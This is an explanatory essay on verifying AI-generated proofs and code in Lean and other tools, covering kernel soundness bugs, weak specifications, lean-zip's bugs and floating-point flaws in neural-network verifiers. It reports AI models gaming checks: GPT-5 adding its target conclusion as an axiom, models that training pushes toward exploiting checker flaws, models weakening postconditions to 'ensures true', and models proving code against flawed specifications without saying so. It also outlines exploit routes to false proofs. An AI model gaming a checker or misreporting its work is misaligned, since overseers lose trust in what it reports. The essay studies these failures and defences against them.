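Formalization can also show that a published argument is wrong. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

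According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors found were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. In 34 places, about one every 440 pages, the team had to depart from the published record in a way it considered noteworthy.

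The most serious case concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Experts had relied on the faulty argument, and the agents found the fault because Lean requires every step, including those that a human reader would accept without working them out. The proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) takes a different route.

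The statement of the classification is harder to read than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, which makes it a less clear example. Buzzard reports that the file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of these lines contain the essential definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom Math's code proves it.

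That is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definition of a sporadic group described the wrong object, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would reject any proof of it. A definition that was too loose would be harder to detect. It would add objects to the list, so the claim that every simple group is on the list would still be true, but weaker than mathematicians think.

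### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one the author intended. Buzzard's post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The Fermat statement in Anthropic's proof avoids this with separate conditions that exclude 0 for each of a, b and c.

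People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the false version. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved. OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics papers included 290 with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI described the files only as code that accompanied the papers, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily conclude that Lean had checked the main result.

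A Lean file can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. Their objection concerns what readers may conclude about the written argument. A Lean proof can establish the theorem even if that argument fails. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, includes a Navier–Stokes blow-up result among his examples of formalized theorems.

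The Unbalanced Group Theorem shows why the distinction matters. Axiom Math's team announced that it had taken a different route from the published proof. If an AI system had repaired that proof without reporting the change, Lean would have accepted the result, and readers might have concluded that the published version was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will stop. No program can solve the halting problem for every input, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. A mathematician can still read a particular translation, such as the four-line formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and confirm that it matches the original claim.

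*Adversarial inputs*, a page of documentation about Lean's type checking, points out that a minimal checker does not protect against declarations that are logically sound but designed to fool a person. An author could redefine a basic concept deep in a library, where referees are unlikely to look, so that the final theorem looks familiar but means something else.

Open-ended tasks create a similar loophole. Suppose a challenge lets the solver choose a statement S and asks for a proof that a conjecture is equivalent to S. The organizers want S to be "true" or "false", which would settle the conjecture. Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package index, explains that a solver can choose the conjecture itself as S, which makes the proof trivial but still valid. GPT-5 did something close to this in the logic problems when it added the conclusion it had to prove as an axiom. Listing the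 axioms exposes GPT-5's addition but not the trivial choice of S, because the proof of equivalence needs no extra axiom.

### Approval that bypasses the kernel

Software that trains or evaluates a model often sends the model's file to Lean and counts the proof as correct if Lean returns no errors and no warnings about missing steps. This gives the right result only if Lean reports every gap.

In 2025, users of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model that writes Lean proofs, discovered that this assumption had failed. Some of the model's apparent successes used `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a useful lemma and is intended for drafts. A bug in the version of Lean that DeepSeek used could hide that the proof was unfinished. The evaluation software treated the absence of an error message as success, although the kernel had never accepted a complete proof. The kernel worked correctly,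 and the fault was in the exact software around it.

In a May post on Lean's discussion forum, Rute (2025) called for a standard tool that compares a proof with a reference statement and a permitted set of axioms. He would accept a tool that rejected some valid proofs, as long as it never accepted an invalid one. If it ever did, he wanted Lean's developers to treat the failure as seriously as a kernel bug.

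Another way to bypass the kernel is to use Lean's compiler. When a proof depends on a calculation that would take the kernel too long, Lean can compile the calculation into machine code, run it and add the result as an axiom. This is called native evaluation, and it makes the compiler part of the trusted base. The result can be trusted only if the compiled code gives the same results as the logical definition.

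Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case in which a function's logical definition and compiled code differed. The security company was using GPT-5.6 to review Lean's code and found a fault in a text-handling function. For one extreme input, the logical definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave a non-empty one. Lean could therefore prove that the two strings were equal, a contradiction from which any statement follows. The researchers used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor displayed its blue check marks.

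Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. The kernel reasoned correctly from a false axiom it was given, just as an interpreter correctly multiplies the wrong numbers. The list of axioms included a fourth entry that named native evaluation. A developer had a partial fix about 90 minutes after the report, and the Lean project closed the issue five days later.

### Bugs in the kernel

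A soundness bug in the kernel is more serious, because it lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Four Lean releases fixed such bugs between July 22 and September 14, 2026. The people who reported the bugs had often used AI models to help find them.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits the first of these discoveries to Patrick Hulin, who worked with GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to reject certain definitions containing a variable with no meaning there. To exploit the bug, an attacker had to run code in the same process as the kernel. The bug gave attackers little new, because such code could already make Lean accept a bad proof in cruder ways.

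The next bug attracted far more attention because it appeared to settle a famous problem. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that claimed to disprove the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it.

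Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it as issue 14576. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post that quotes the developers' account, explains the flaw. For some complicated data types, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. This type omits parameters that play no part in the data, so the kernel never checked what an author had put in them. An earlier stage of Lean does check those parameters, so an author could trigger the flaw only by bypassing that stage and sending the declaration directly to the kernel. The developers regard the flaw as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic, and they had a fix an hour after the report.

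The Collatz file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the parameters that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it had a different bug and failed to verify a type's name in another kind of expression. The file was constructed to contain that kind of expression in the part that Lean's kernel skipped, so both kernels accepted it. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before the Lean report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

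The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three further routes to a false proof. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three with the company's internal models:

- The kernel's answer could depend on the order of its questions. Its test for whether two expressions are equal sometimes misses an equality, so it may recognize that A equals B and that B equals C but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. It would then accept A = C if it had already compared the other pairs, and otherwise might not. A crafted input used this to obtain a rule whose type disagreed with how it computed.
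- The kernel treated "cannot tell" as "no". Lean regards all proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must not allow anyone to extract data from a proof. Otherwise one proof that some number exists could yield 3 and another could yield 5, and Lean would conclude that 3 = 5. When the kernel couldn't tell whether something was a statement, it assumed that it wasn't and skipped this safeguard.
- A counter could overflow. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory, and it stored the count in 32 bits. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the count return to zero while the object was still in use. This corrupted the kernel's memory.

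The kernel's guarantee depends on the computer's memory as well as the kernel's rules, so the last flaw matters even though it has nothing to do with mathematics. The same release also blocks builds with older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in those versions can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

Proof assistants had soundness bugs long before AI wrote proofs. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz file, notes that users have found them in Isabelle and many other systems. A mathematician trying to write a valid proof is very unlikely to trigger such a bug. All three flaws fixed in Lean 4.34.0 require deliberately constructed input. The Lean Language Reference nevertheless puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, because the intent behind them is unknown.

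### How training finds rare flaws

A language model can exploit a flaw in a proof checker without any intention to deceive. Developers often train a model by having it attempt many proofs and rewarding the ones that the checker accepts. A proof accepted because of a flaw earns the same reward as a correct proof, so training makes the model more likely to exploit the flaw again.

Suppose a model makes a million attempts at very hard problems. It finds 200 valid proofs, and one attempt in 10,000 happens to exploit a flaw, which adds 100 false ones. A third of the accepted proofs are false. Now suppose the developers train the model to imitate the accepted proofs until it exploits the flaw in a third of its attempts. This works on every problem, so the next million attempts produce about 333,000 false proofs. If 1 per cent of the other attempts now succeed, they add fewer than 7,000 valid proofs,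 and about 98 per cent of the accepted proofs are false. Real training changes a model more gradually, but it also pushes the model towards exploiting the flaw.

Hard problems make this worse. On an easy problem, genuine proofs provide most of the reward because they greatly outnumber ones that exploit a flaw by luck. On a problem that the model can't solve, or on a false statement, every accepted proof exploits a flaw. The success rate still keeps rising, which looks like progress to anyone who counts only accepted proofs.

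A more capable model can make a flawed checker's acceptances less reliable, which cannot happen with a sound checker. A weak model may find none of the flaws, so every proof it gets accepted is correct, while a stronger model finds both correct proofs and flaws that let incorrect ones through. How often a checker has failed with human users is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fail when a model is optimizing against it.

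Developers can test the checking by including false statements, such as 2 + 2 = 5, among the training problems. If a proof of one is accepted, the checking has a fault, and the developers can stop training and look for the cause before the model learns to exploit it on other problems. This test doesn't detect statements that are true but weaker than intended.

### Which checks would have caught which failures

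An axiom audit is the easiest defense. The user runs `#print axioms` and confirms that only the three standard axioms appear. This exposes the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It also catches unfinished proofs like those from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, because they either add `sorryAx` to the list or leave no theorem to inspect. But a proof that exploits a kernel bug needs no extra axiom, so the list for the Collatz file would have shown nothing wrong.

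Comparator, the tool that Anthropic used on its Fermat proof, is a much stronger check. The user writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with its proof missing, and the model or another party submits a solution. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its code from interfering with the rest of the machine, and exports the resulting proof as data. It then confirms three things:

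- The statement, including every definition it uses, is identical in the two files.
- The proof uses only the permitted axioms.
- The kernel accepts the exported proof from scratch.

The sandbox is necessary because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it. If a user compiles a hostile solution before running comparator, the solution's code could alter the challenge file. The solution would then match a statement that the user never wrote.

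Comparator can't check whether the challenge states the right theorem. OpenAI's Lean file for Lech's conjecture, which is kept in a folder of comparator challenges, states the corollary. A successful comparison with that file would confirm that OpenAI had proved the corollary. To find out whether Lean had checked the main theorem, someone would have to write a challenge from the paper or read the existing one carefully.

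Comparator also depends on a correct kernel. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Collatz bug could get a false proof past comparator too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists another soundness bug that affected comparator's users and recommends adding an external checker such as nanoda. The table shows what each defense would have done. Where the release notes don't mention comparator, the entry is an inference from the kind of flaw.

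| Failure | Axiom audit | Comparator with Lean's kernel alone | Other kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean file proves only a corollary | Misses it | Catches it if the challenge states the main theorem | Miss it |
| Unfinished proof counted as complete | Catches it | Catches it | Not needed |
| False axiom from compiled code | Catches it | Catches it | Not needed |
| Meaningless variable (Lean 4.32.1) | Misses it | Catches it | Not needed |
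| Collatz file (Lean 4.32.2) | Misses it | Misses it | Current nanoda catches it, a week-old version did not |
| Order of questions (Lean 4.34.0) | Misses it | Probably misses it | Nanoda catches both known exploits |
| "Cannot tell" treated as "no" (Lean 4.34.0) | Misses it | Probably misses it | Nanoda accepted it, lean4lean probably would not |
| Counter overflow (Lean 4.34.0) | Misses it | Probably misses it | Kernels not built on Lean's runtime catch it |

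Independent kernels help most when they have different bugs. The Collatz file had to exploit two unrelated bugs, which is much harder than exploiting one. But kernels that follow the same design can share a flaw. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the Collatz bug because it ported its handling of these data types from the official code. Nanoda is a separate program, yet it accepted the false proof that treated "cannot tell" as "no". Agreement between two kernels is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, especially when a model can search for a false proof that both accept.

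For proofs from an untrusted source, the Lean Language Reference recommends a "paranoid" setting, in which comparator requires several kernels to agree. Lean now ships with five: its own, nanoda, lean4lean, and two with formal proofs of correctness, con-leche and con-ron. The result still depends on Lean's logic being consistent, comparator and its sandbox working, and no bug affecting all the kernels at once. The sandbox has a known weakness, and Reservoir's instructions include a workaround for it.

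Adversarial testing looks for flaws before they can be exploited in a dishonest proof or during training. Selsam's work at OpenAI found three ways to construct a false proof that years of ordinary use had not revealed. The developers fixed all three and added checks to neighboring parts of the kernel. For example, the kernel now checks the rules it generates, so an error in generating one is less likely to lead to a false theorem. But if testing finds no more bugs, that may be because it stopped too early.

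None of this helps users until they install the fixes. The latest version of nanoda, the second kernel, would have rejected Kumar's file, but if a user's installation was a week out of date, both kernels would have accepted the file's disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

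## A program proved correct that still had bugs

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so people can write a program in it and prove theorems about that program. In early 2026 an AI agent did this for a compression program called lean-zip. Within two months a tester had crashed lean-zip with a file of 156 bytes. The theorem is still true, because both bugs were in code it doesn't cover.

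### What the agent proved

Zlib is a widely used C library for compressing data. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes how his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib to Lean with minimal human guidance. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. A faster version was still in progress at the time of the announcement.

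The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 gibibyte, at any compression level, returns the original data. According to de Moura, the size limit is a by-product of the proof. The agent used "fuel", a cap on the number of steps, and chose enough for data up to that size.

Testing could not establish this for every possible input. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. It also covers the decompressor only on data produced by lean-zip's own compressor, whereas an attacker can send the decompressor anything. For files from elsewhere, users have to rely on lean-zip's other theorems and on tests.

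### 105 million test runs

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested lean-zip with a Claude agent, first removing the theorems and documentation so that signs that the code was verified wouldn't lead the agent to give up. The tester also removed lean-zip's optional links to the original C library.

The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect illegal memory access. It also wrote 48 attack files by hand, modeled on known zlib vulnerabilities. It found two bugs in 105,823,818 runs.

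One bug was in the archive parser, the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP files. A ZIP file's header gives the size in bytes of each compressed item. The parser requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program does this check first.

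The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It calculated this sum in 64 bits, so any total of 2⁶⁴ or more started again from zero. If a ZIP header gave the size as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23. The runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then read the file's contents into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. This is a heap buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program.

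The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) reports a fix on April 14. The faulty code now gives an out-of-memory error, and the developers added overflow checks to related memory requests. *Lean 4.28.1* (2026) brought the same fix to an older version.

### Verified code, unverified code and the runtime

The table shows where the proofs applied and what the tester found in each part.

| Part | Did the proofs cover it? | Result of the testing |
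|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression functions | Yes, for the stated properties | No memory errors |
| Archive parser | No, it had no theorems | Crash on a false size |
| Lean's runtime | No, the proofs assume it works | Heap buffer overflow |

The stripped-down program still included the archive parser, so the article is wrong to call the program "purely the verified code". The article later says that the parser never had any theorems.

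The runtime is part of the trusted base but separate from the kernel, so the overflow doesn't cast doubt on the proof. It does mean that a running copy of lean-zip could behave differently from the functions in the theorem. Both bugs began with the same unchecked number in the ZIP header. If someone had proved that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains, lean-zip would have rejected both files before they reached the runtime's faulty sum.

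The project's documentation, kim-em's *lean-zip*, lists further limits. For example, a local attacker could redirect a file while lean-zip is extracting an archive, and decompression in streaming mode has no built-in limit on output. The documentation also describes the package as "bindings" for zlib, meaning links to the C library, and its examples use functions with different names from those in the theorem. A user who copies the examples may well be running the original C code, which the theorem doesn't cover.

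### Is lean-zip "proved correct"?

De Moura's slides, *Lean* (2026), say that the AI proved the code correct: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." Even the main theorem is narrower than that, since it excludes inputs of 1 gibibyte or more.

People who defend the label point out that the tester found no error in the verified functions. Developers can repair the parser and the runtime without changing the theorem or its proof. On this view, the article's title is misleading because it suggests that Lean accepted a false proof. The article concedes that both bugs were outside what the proofs cover, and its testing is evidence in favor of verification. It compares the result with 2011 tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler. Those tests found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

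The tester's argument is that a crash is a bug to the user wherever it starts, because people run whole programs. Someone who opens a malicious archive runs the parser, the verified functions and the runtime together, and all three share memory. If the runtime corrupts that memory, even the verified functions can return wrong results.

Both sides agree on the facts but disagree about what "the program" includes. The defenders are right about the proof, but "lean-zip is proved correct" is too broad. A more accurate statement is that its compression and decompression functions are proved to return the original data for inputs below 1 gibibyte.

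### A sorting function that returns nothing

A model that writes the code, the specification and the proof together can choose a theorem that is easy to prove. De Moura argues that a proof, unlike a test suite, cannot be gamed, but that is true only if someone other than the model chose the theorem.

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the model writes the specification "the output is in order". A function that always returns an empty list is useless to the user, but it can be proved to meet this specification because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

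The obvious repair is to also require that the output contain the same items as the input. This rules out the empty list, but the wording matters when a number appears twice. The table shows three possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 2, 1.

| Output | In order | Same values | Same number of each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

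If "the same items" means only the same values, a sorting function may drop duplicates. Requiring the same number of each value leaves exactly one acceptable output for every input, but it still doesn't limit how long the function may take.

A specification can also be too weak because it excludes inputs. If it requires a sorted result only for lists with at most one item, a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it.

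AI models do write specifications like these. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example for a function that should swap the case of a letter and leave other characters alone. The specification covers only lowercase letters and requires only that the result be a capital letter, so a function that turns b into Q would satisfy it. The verifier accepted this specification, and it also accepted `ensures true`, which requires nothing.

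### How often specifications are weak or empty

Most benchmarks of AI-written verified code use Lean, Dafny or Verus. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for the language Rust. Both pass most of the proof work to an SMT solver.

The most extreme result comes from Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny using another group's published method. On a standard set of simple problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of 1,640 attempts. Of those, 94.7 per cent had no postcondition (a statement of what the output must satisfy), so the verifier had confirmed basic properties such as termination, but not that the program gives the right answer. Still, 92.6 per cent of all attempts passed the ordinary tests. The example in the prompt also had no postcondition, so the omissions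 probably reflect the method more than the model's tendencies.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to a separately written specification. Among the programs it fully verified, 11.5 per cent on one set of Rust problems and 14.8 per cent on another still failed hidden tests. These failures could come from weak specifications, errors in translating the code from Dafny to Rust, or errors in the tests, and the figures don't show which cause matters most. On the second set, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them, or 41 per cent, had specifications that also passed a further check, which ran the specifications on right and wrong answers.

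A model that makes a mistake in a program can also write that mistake into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs, each with a description of what the program should do. A faithful specification should make verification fail, because the code is wrong. For each model, only about a quarter of the programs got a usable specification that the researchers could classify as faithful. Between 4 and 9 per cent of the faulty programs passed verification. In 60 per cent of these cases, the specification followed the faulty code, and in the rest it was too weak to expose the fault. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the models could probably have done better.

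Part of the reason is that a specification copied from the code is the easiest kind to prove. One correct program in the study calculated the number of cells in a diamond shape as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it at once, as it would have even if the formula had been wrong. When GPT-5.5 was also given the description, it defined the shape step by step, as the description did, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof.

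A model that is given the specification can't weaken it, but the specification may already be poor. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models thousands of ready-made specifications. At least one model succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. When the researchers inspected a sample of the successes, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language or from English.

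Specifications written by people can be worse. *CLEVER* (2025) is a set of 161 Lean problems in which the model must prove its code correct against a hidden, human-written specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports flaws in 80 of these specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. A common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list has items, the result is the largest" becomes "the list has items and the result is the largest", which no program can satisfy for an empty list. Other flaws made a specification too weak. The models often proved code correct against flawed specifications without reporting a problem.

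Models have improved quickly at the rest of the task. On CLEVER, the best systems in the original evaluation completed 1 of the 161 problems from start to finish. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59, with better tools and more time. *VeriContest* (2026) tested models on harder problems from programming contests. The strongest model wrote correct code for 97.5 per cent of them, but correct specifications for only 57.2 per cent and proofs for 13.8 per cent. As proofs get easier to produce, weak specifications will account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

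### Separating the specification from the proof

The simplest safeguard is to have someone other than the prover write or approve the specification, and then stop the prover from changing it. Bursuc and colleagues used software to block such changes, because models sometimes replaced a difficult postcondition with `ensures true`. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, this could be a program that repeatedly removes the smallest remaining number. The model then has to prove that its fast version always gives the same output.

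The errors in CLEVER show that specifications written by people can still be wrong. Comparing two independently written specifications helps catch such errors. Sosso and colleagues found most of the flaws this way, while attempts to prove code correct exposed only about half. But the comparison must also confirm that some program can satisfy each specification. Claude twice proved that its specification was equivalent to CLEVER's even though, for some input, neither allowed any answer.

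Letting one model write everything can still help find bugs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote specifications and more than 1,200 checked theorms for three real codebases with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Those bugs are real whoever wrote the specifications, but a successful proof needs more scrutiny because it may only show that the specification was too easy to satisfy.

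### Trying to satisfy the specification with wrong code

Testers can check a specification by running it on answers known to be right or wrong. *VERINA* (2025) does this with generated specifications, and VeriContest includes altered test cases that a correct specification must reject. For the sorting function, a tester could try a program that returns an empty list, one that drops repeated numbers and one that returns its input unchanged. The specification "the output is in order" rejects only the last, so it needs strengthening.

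*Spec-Harness* shows how to automate the idea with mutants, which are copies of a program with small deliberate errors. A good specification should make verification fail for most of them. An exact specification for the case-swapping function scored 0.94 on this measure, and the weak one scored 0.36. The empty specification scored 0.09 instead of zero because the verifier rejected one mutant for an unrelated reason.

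Testing a specification against mutants doesn't reveal that it repeats a mistake in the code. If a function sorts from largest to smallest by mistake and its specification requires that order, the specification will reject nearly every mutant and look excellent. To catch this, someone has to take the expected answers from the original request. The user wanted smallest to largest, so one expected answer is 1, 1, 2, 3, which the specification rejects.

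Unverified code needs ordinary testing, and fuzzing suits it well because it can find crashes and memory errors without a specification. A tester can also find wrong results by running the same random archives through lean-zip and `unzip` and comparing the output. Testers should also test the runtime and repeat the tests after each repair. Lean's fix, for instance, turns the buffer overflow into an out-of-memory error, but lean-zip's parser still doesn't check the size in the header.

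## A neural network verified on paper and run on a computer

Theorems can be proved about a trained neural network's weights, just as the lean-zip theorems were proved about code. Such a theorem can establish that every input in some region leads to an acceptable output. The best-known examples concern small networks that help drones avoid other aircraft. However, most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers.

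### Collision avoidance in 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early version looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 hidden units and receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It calculates a score for each piece of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

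Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but distances and angles vary continuously, so tests always leave gaps. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that can cover the gaps. The user specifies a region of inputs and a property of the output, and the verifier searches for an input in the region that violates the property. If it completes the search without finding one, the property holds for every input in the region. The table shows some of the results.

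| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | Advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
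| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | Advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation | Advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tested |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the property was stricter than it needed to be. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may continue to recommend a turn when the other aircraft is already far away.

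### A proof by cases

The hidden units in these networks are ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. A unit is active if it passes its input through unchanged and inactive if it outputs zero. Once we know which units are active, the network is a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can then determine whether any input satisfies those equations and violates the property.

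Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input, x, and two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The output y is the sum of the two. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each unit outputs at most 1, but this only shows that y is at most 2. We therefore assume that some input gives y > 1 and consider two cases:

- If the unit ReLU(x) is active, x is at least 0. The other unit then outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. This contradicts y > 1.
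- If ReLU(x) is inactive, x is at most 0. The other unit then outputs −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. This contradicts y > 1 too.

Two short calculations thus settle the question for infinitely many inputs. Two units can require up to four cases, but here the state of one determines the state of the other. The second case also exposes a slip in the paper, which describes this network as always returning its input. For x = −0.5 the output is 0.5. (The paper's own demonstration only uses inputs from 0 to 1, where the description is correct.)

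With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids nearly all of them. It lets a unit's input and output be inconsistent temporarily, repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after five repairs. It also keeps narrowing the range of each unit. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the ranges often determined which case applied to each of the others. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the algorithm to image-recognition networks.

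### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Reluplex checks a network defined over the real numbers, but it does its own calculations in floating point because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. The computer on the drone also rounds, so the network it runs differs slightly from the one in the proof. Sah's proof for the built-in calculator allows for such rounding, but most proofs about trained networks do not.

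Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make a verifier's conclusions about a network wrong. They developed an efficient search for inputs that disprove a verifier's claims about an existing network, and constructed networks that led another kind of verifier to wrong conclusions. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues designed a network to cause numerical errors in the optimization software that some verifiers use.

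More careful arithmetic inside the verifier can prevent Zombori's attack, but it does not change what the deployed network computes. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the ideal network, from practical soundness, which concerns the numbers a computer produces. As with language models, those numbers depend on the number format and the order of the additions.

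To test this, they altered a network that reads handwritten digits, making five versions that work normally on some computers and get almost everything wrong on others. Two versions are sensitive to the number format and three to the order of additions. One of the format-sensitive versions was right on 98.11 per cent of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. One of the order-sensitive versions, running on a graphics chip, was right on 0.11 per cent with a batch size of 1 and 98.11 per cent with a batch size of 10.

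Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. A configuration passed if it never certified an altered network as robust. None passed on the format-sensitive networks or on the hardest of the three order-sensitive ones. All ten passed on the easiest order-sensitive network, and four passed on the middle one. Szász and colleagues attribute those four passes to luck, since nothing in the verifiers' design guarantees them.

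The hardest version is debatable as a test because its hidden behavior did not appear in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried. They reply that nobody can reliably list every order of addition a complex system might use, so a verifier should cover them all. It is fair to demand this of a proof, but the format-sensitive networks are better evidence of a practical danger because they fail on real computers.

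Their paper offers no practically sound verifier, but it suggests that the problem is much easier if the computer always adds in the same order, because a verifier can then use the same order and rounding rules. Repeatable execution of the kind Vosti provides for language models would therefore help.

### Ordinary networks and altered ones

Szász and colleagues built their networks to deceive, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examines ordinary ones. Its method uses a number L that limits how fast the top score's lead over the others can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is greater than L × ε, every input within distance ε of the original gets the same answer. For example, if L is 8 and ε is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 2.4, so a lead of 2.5 is enough for a certificate.

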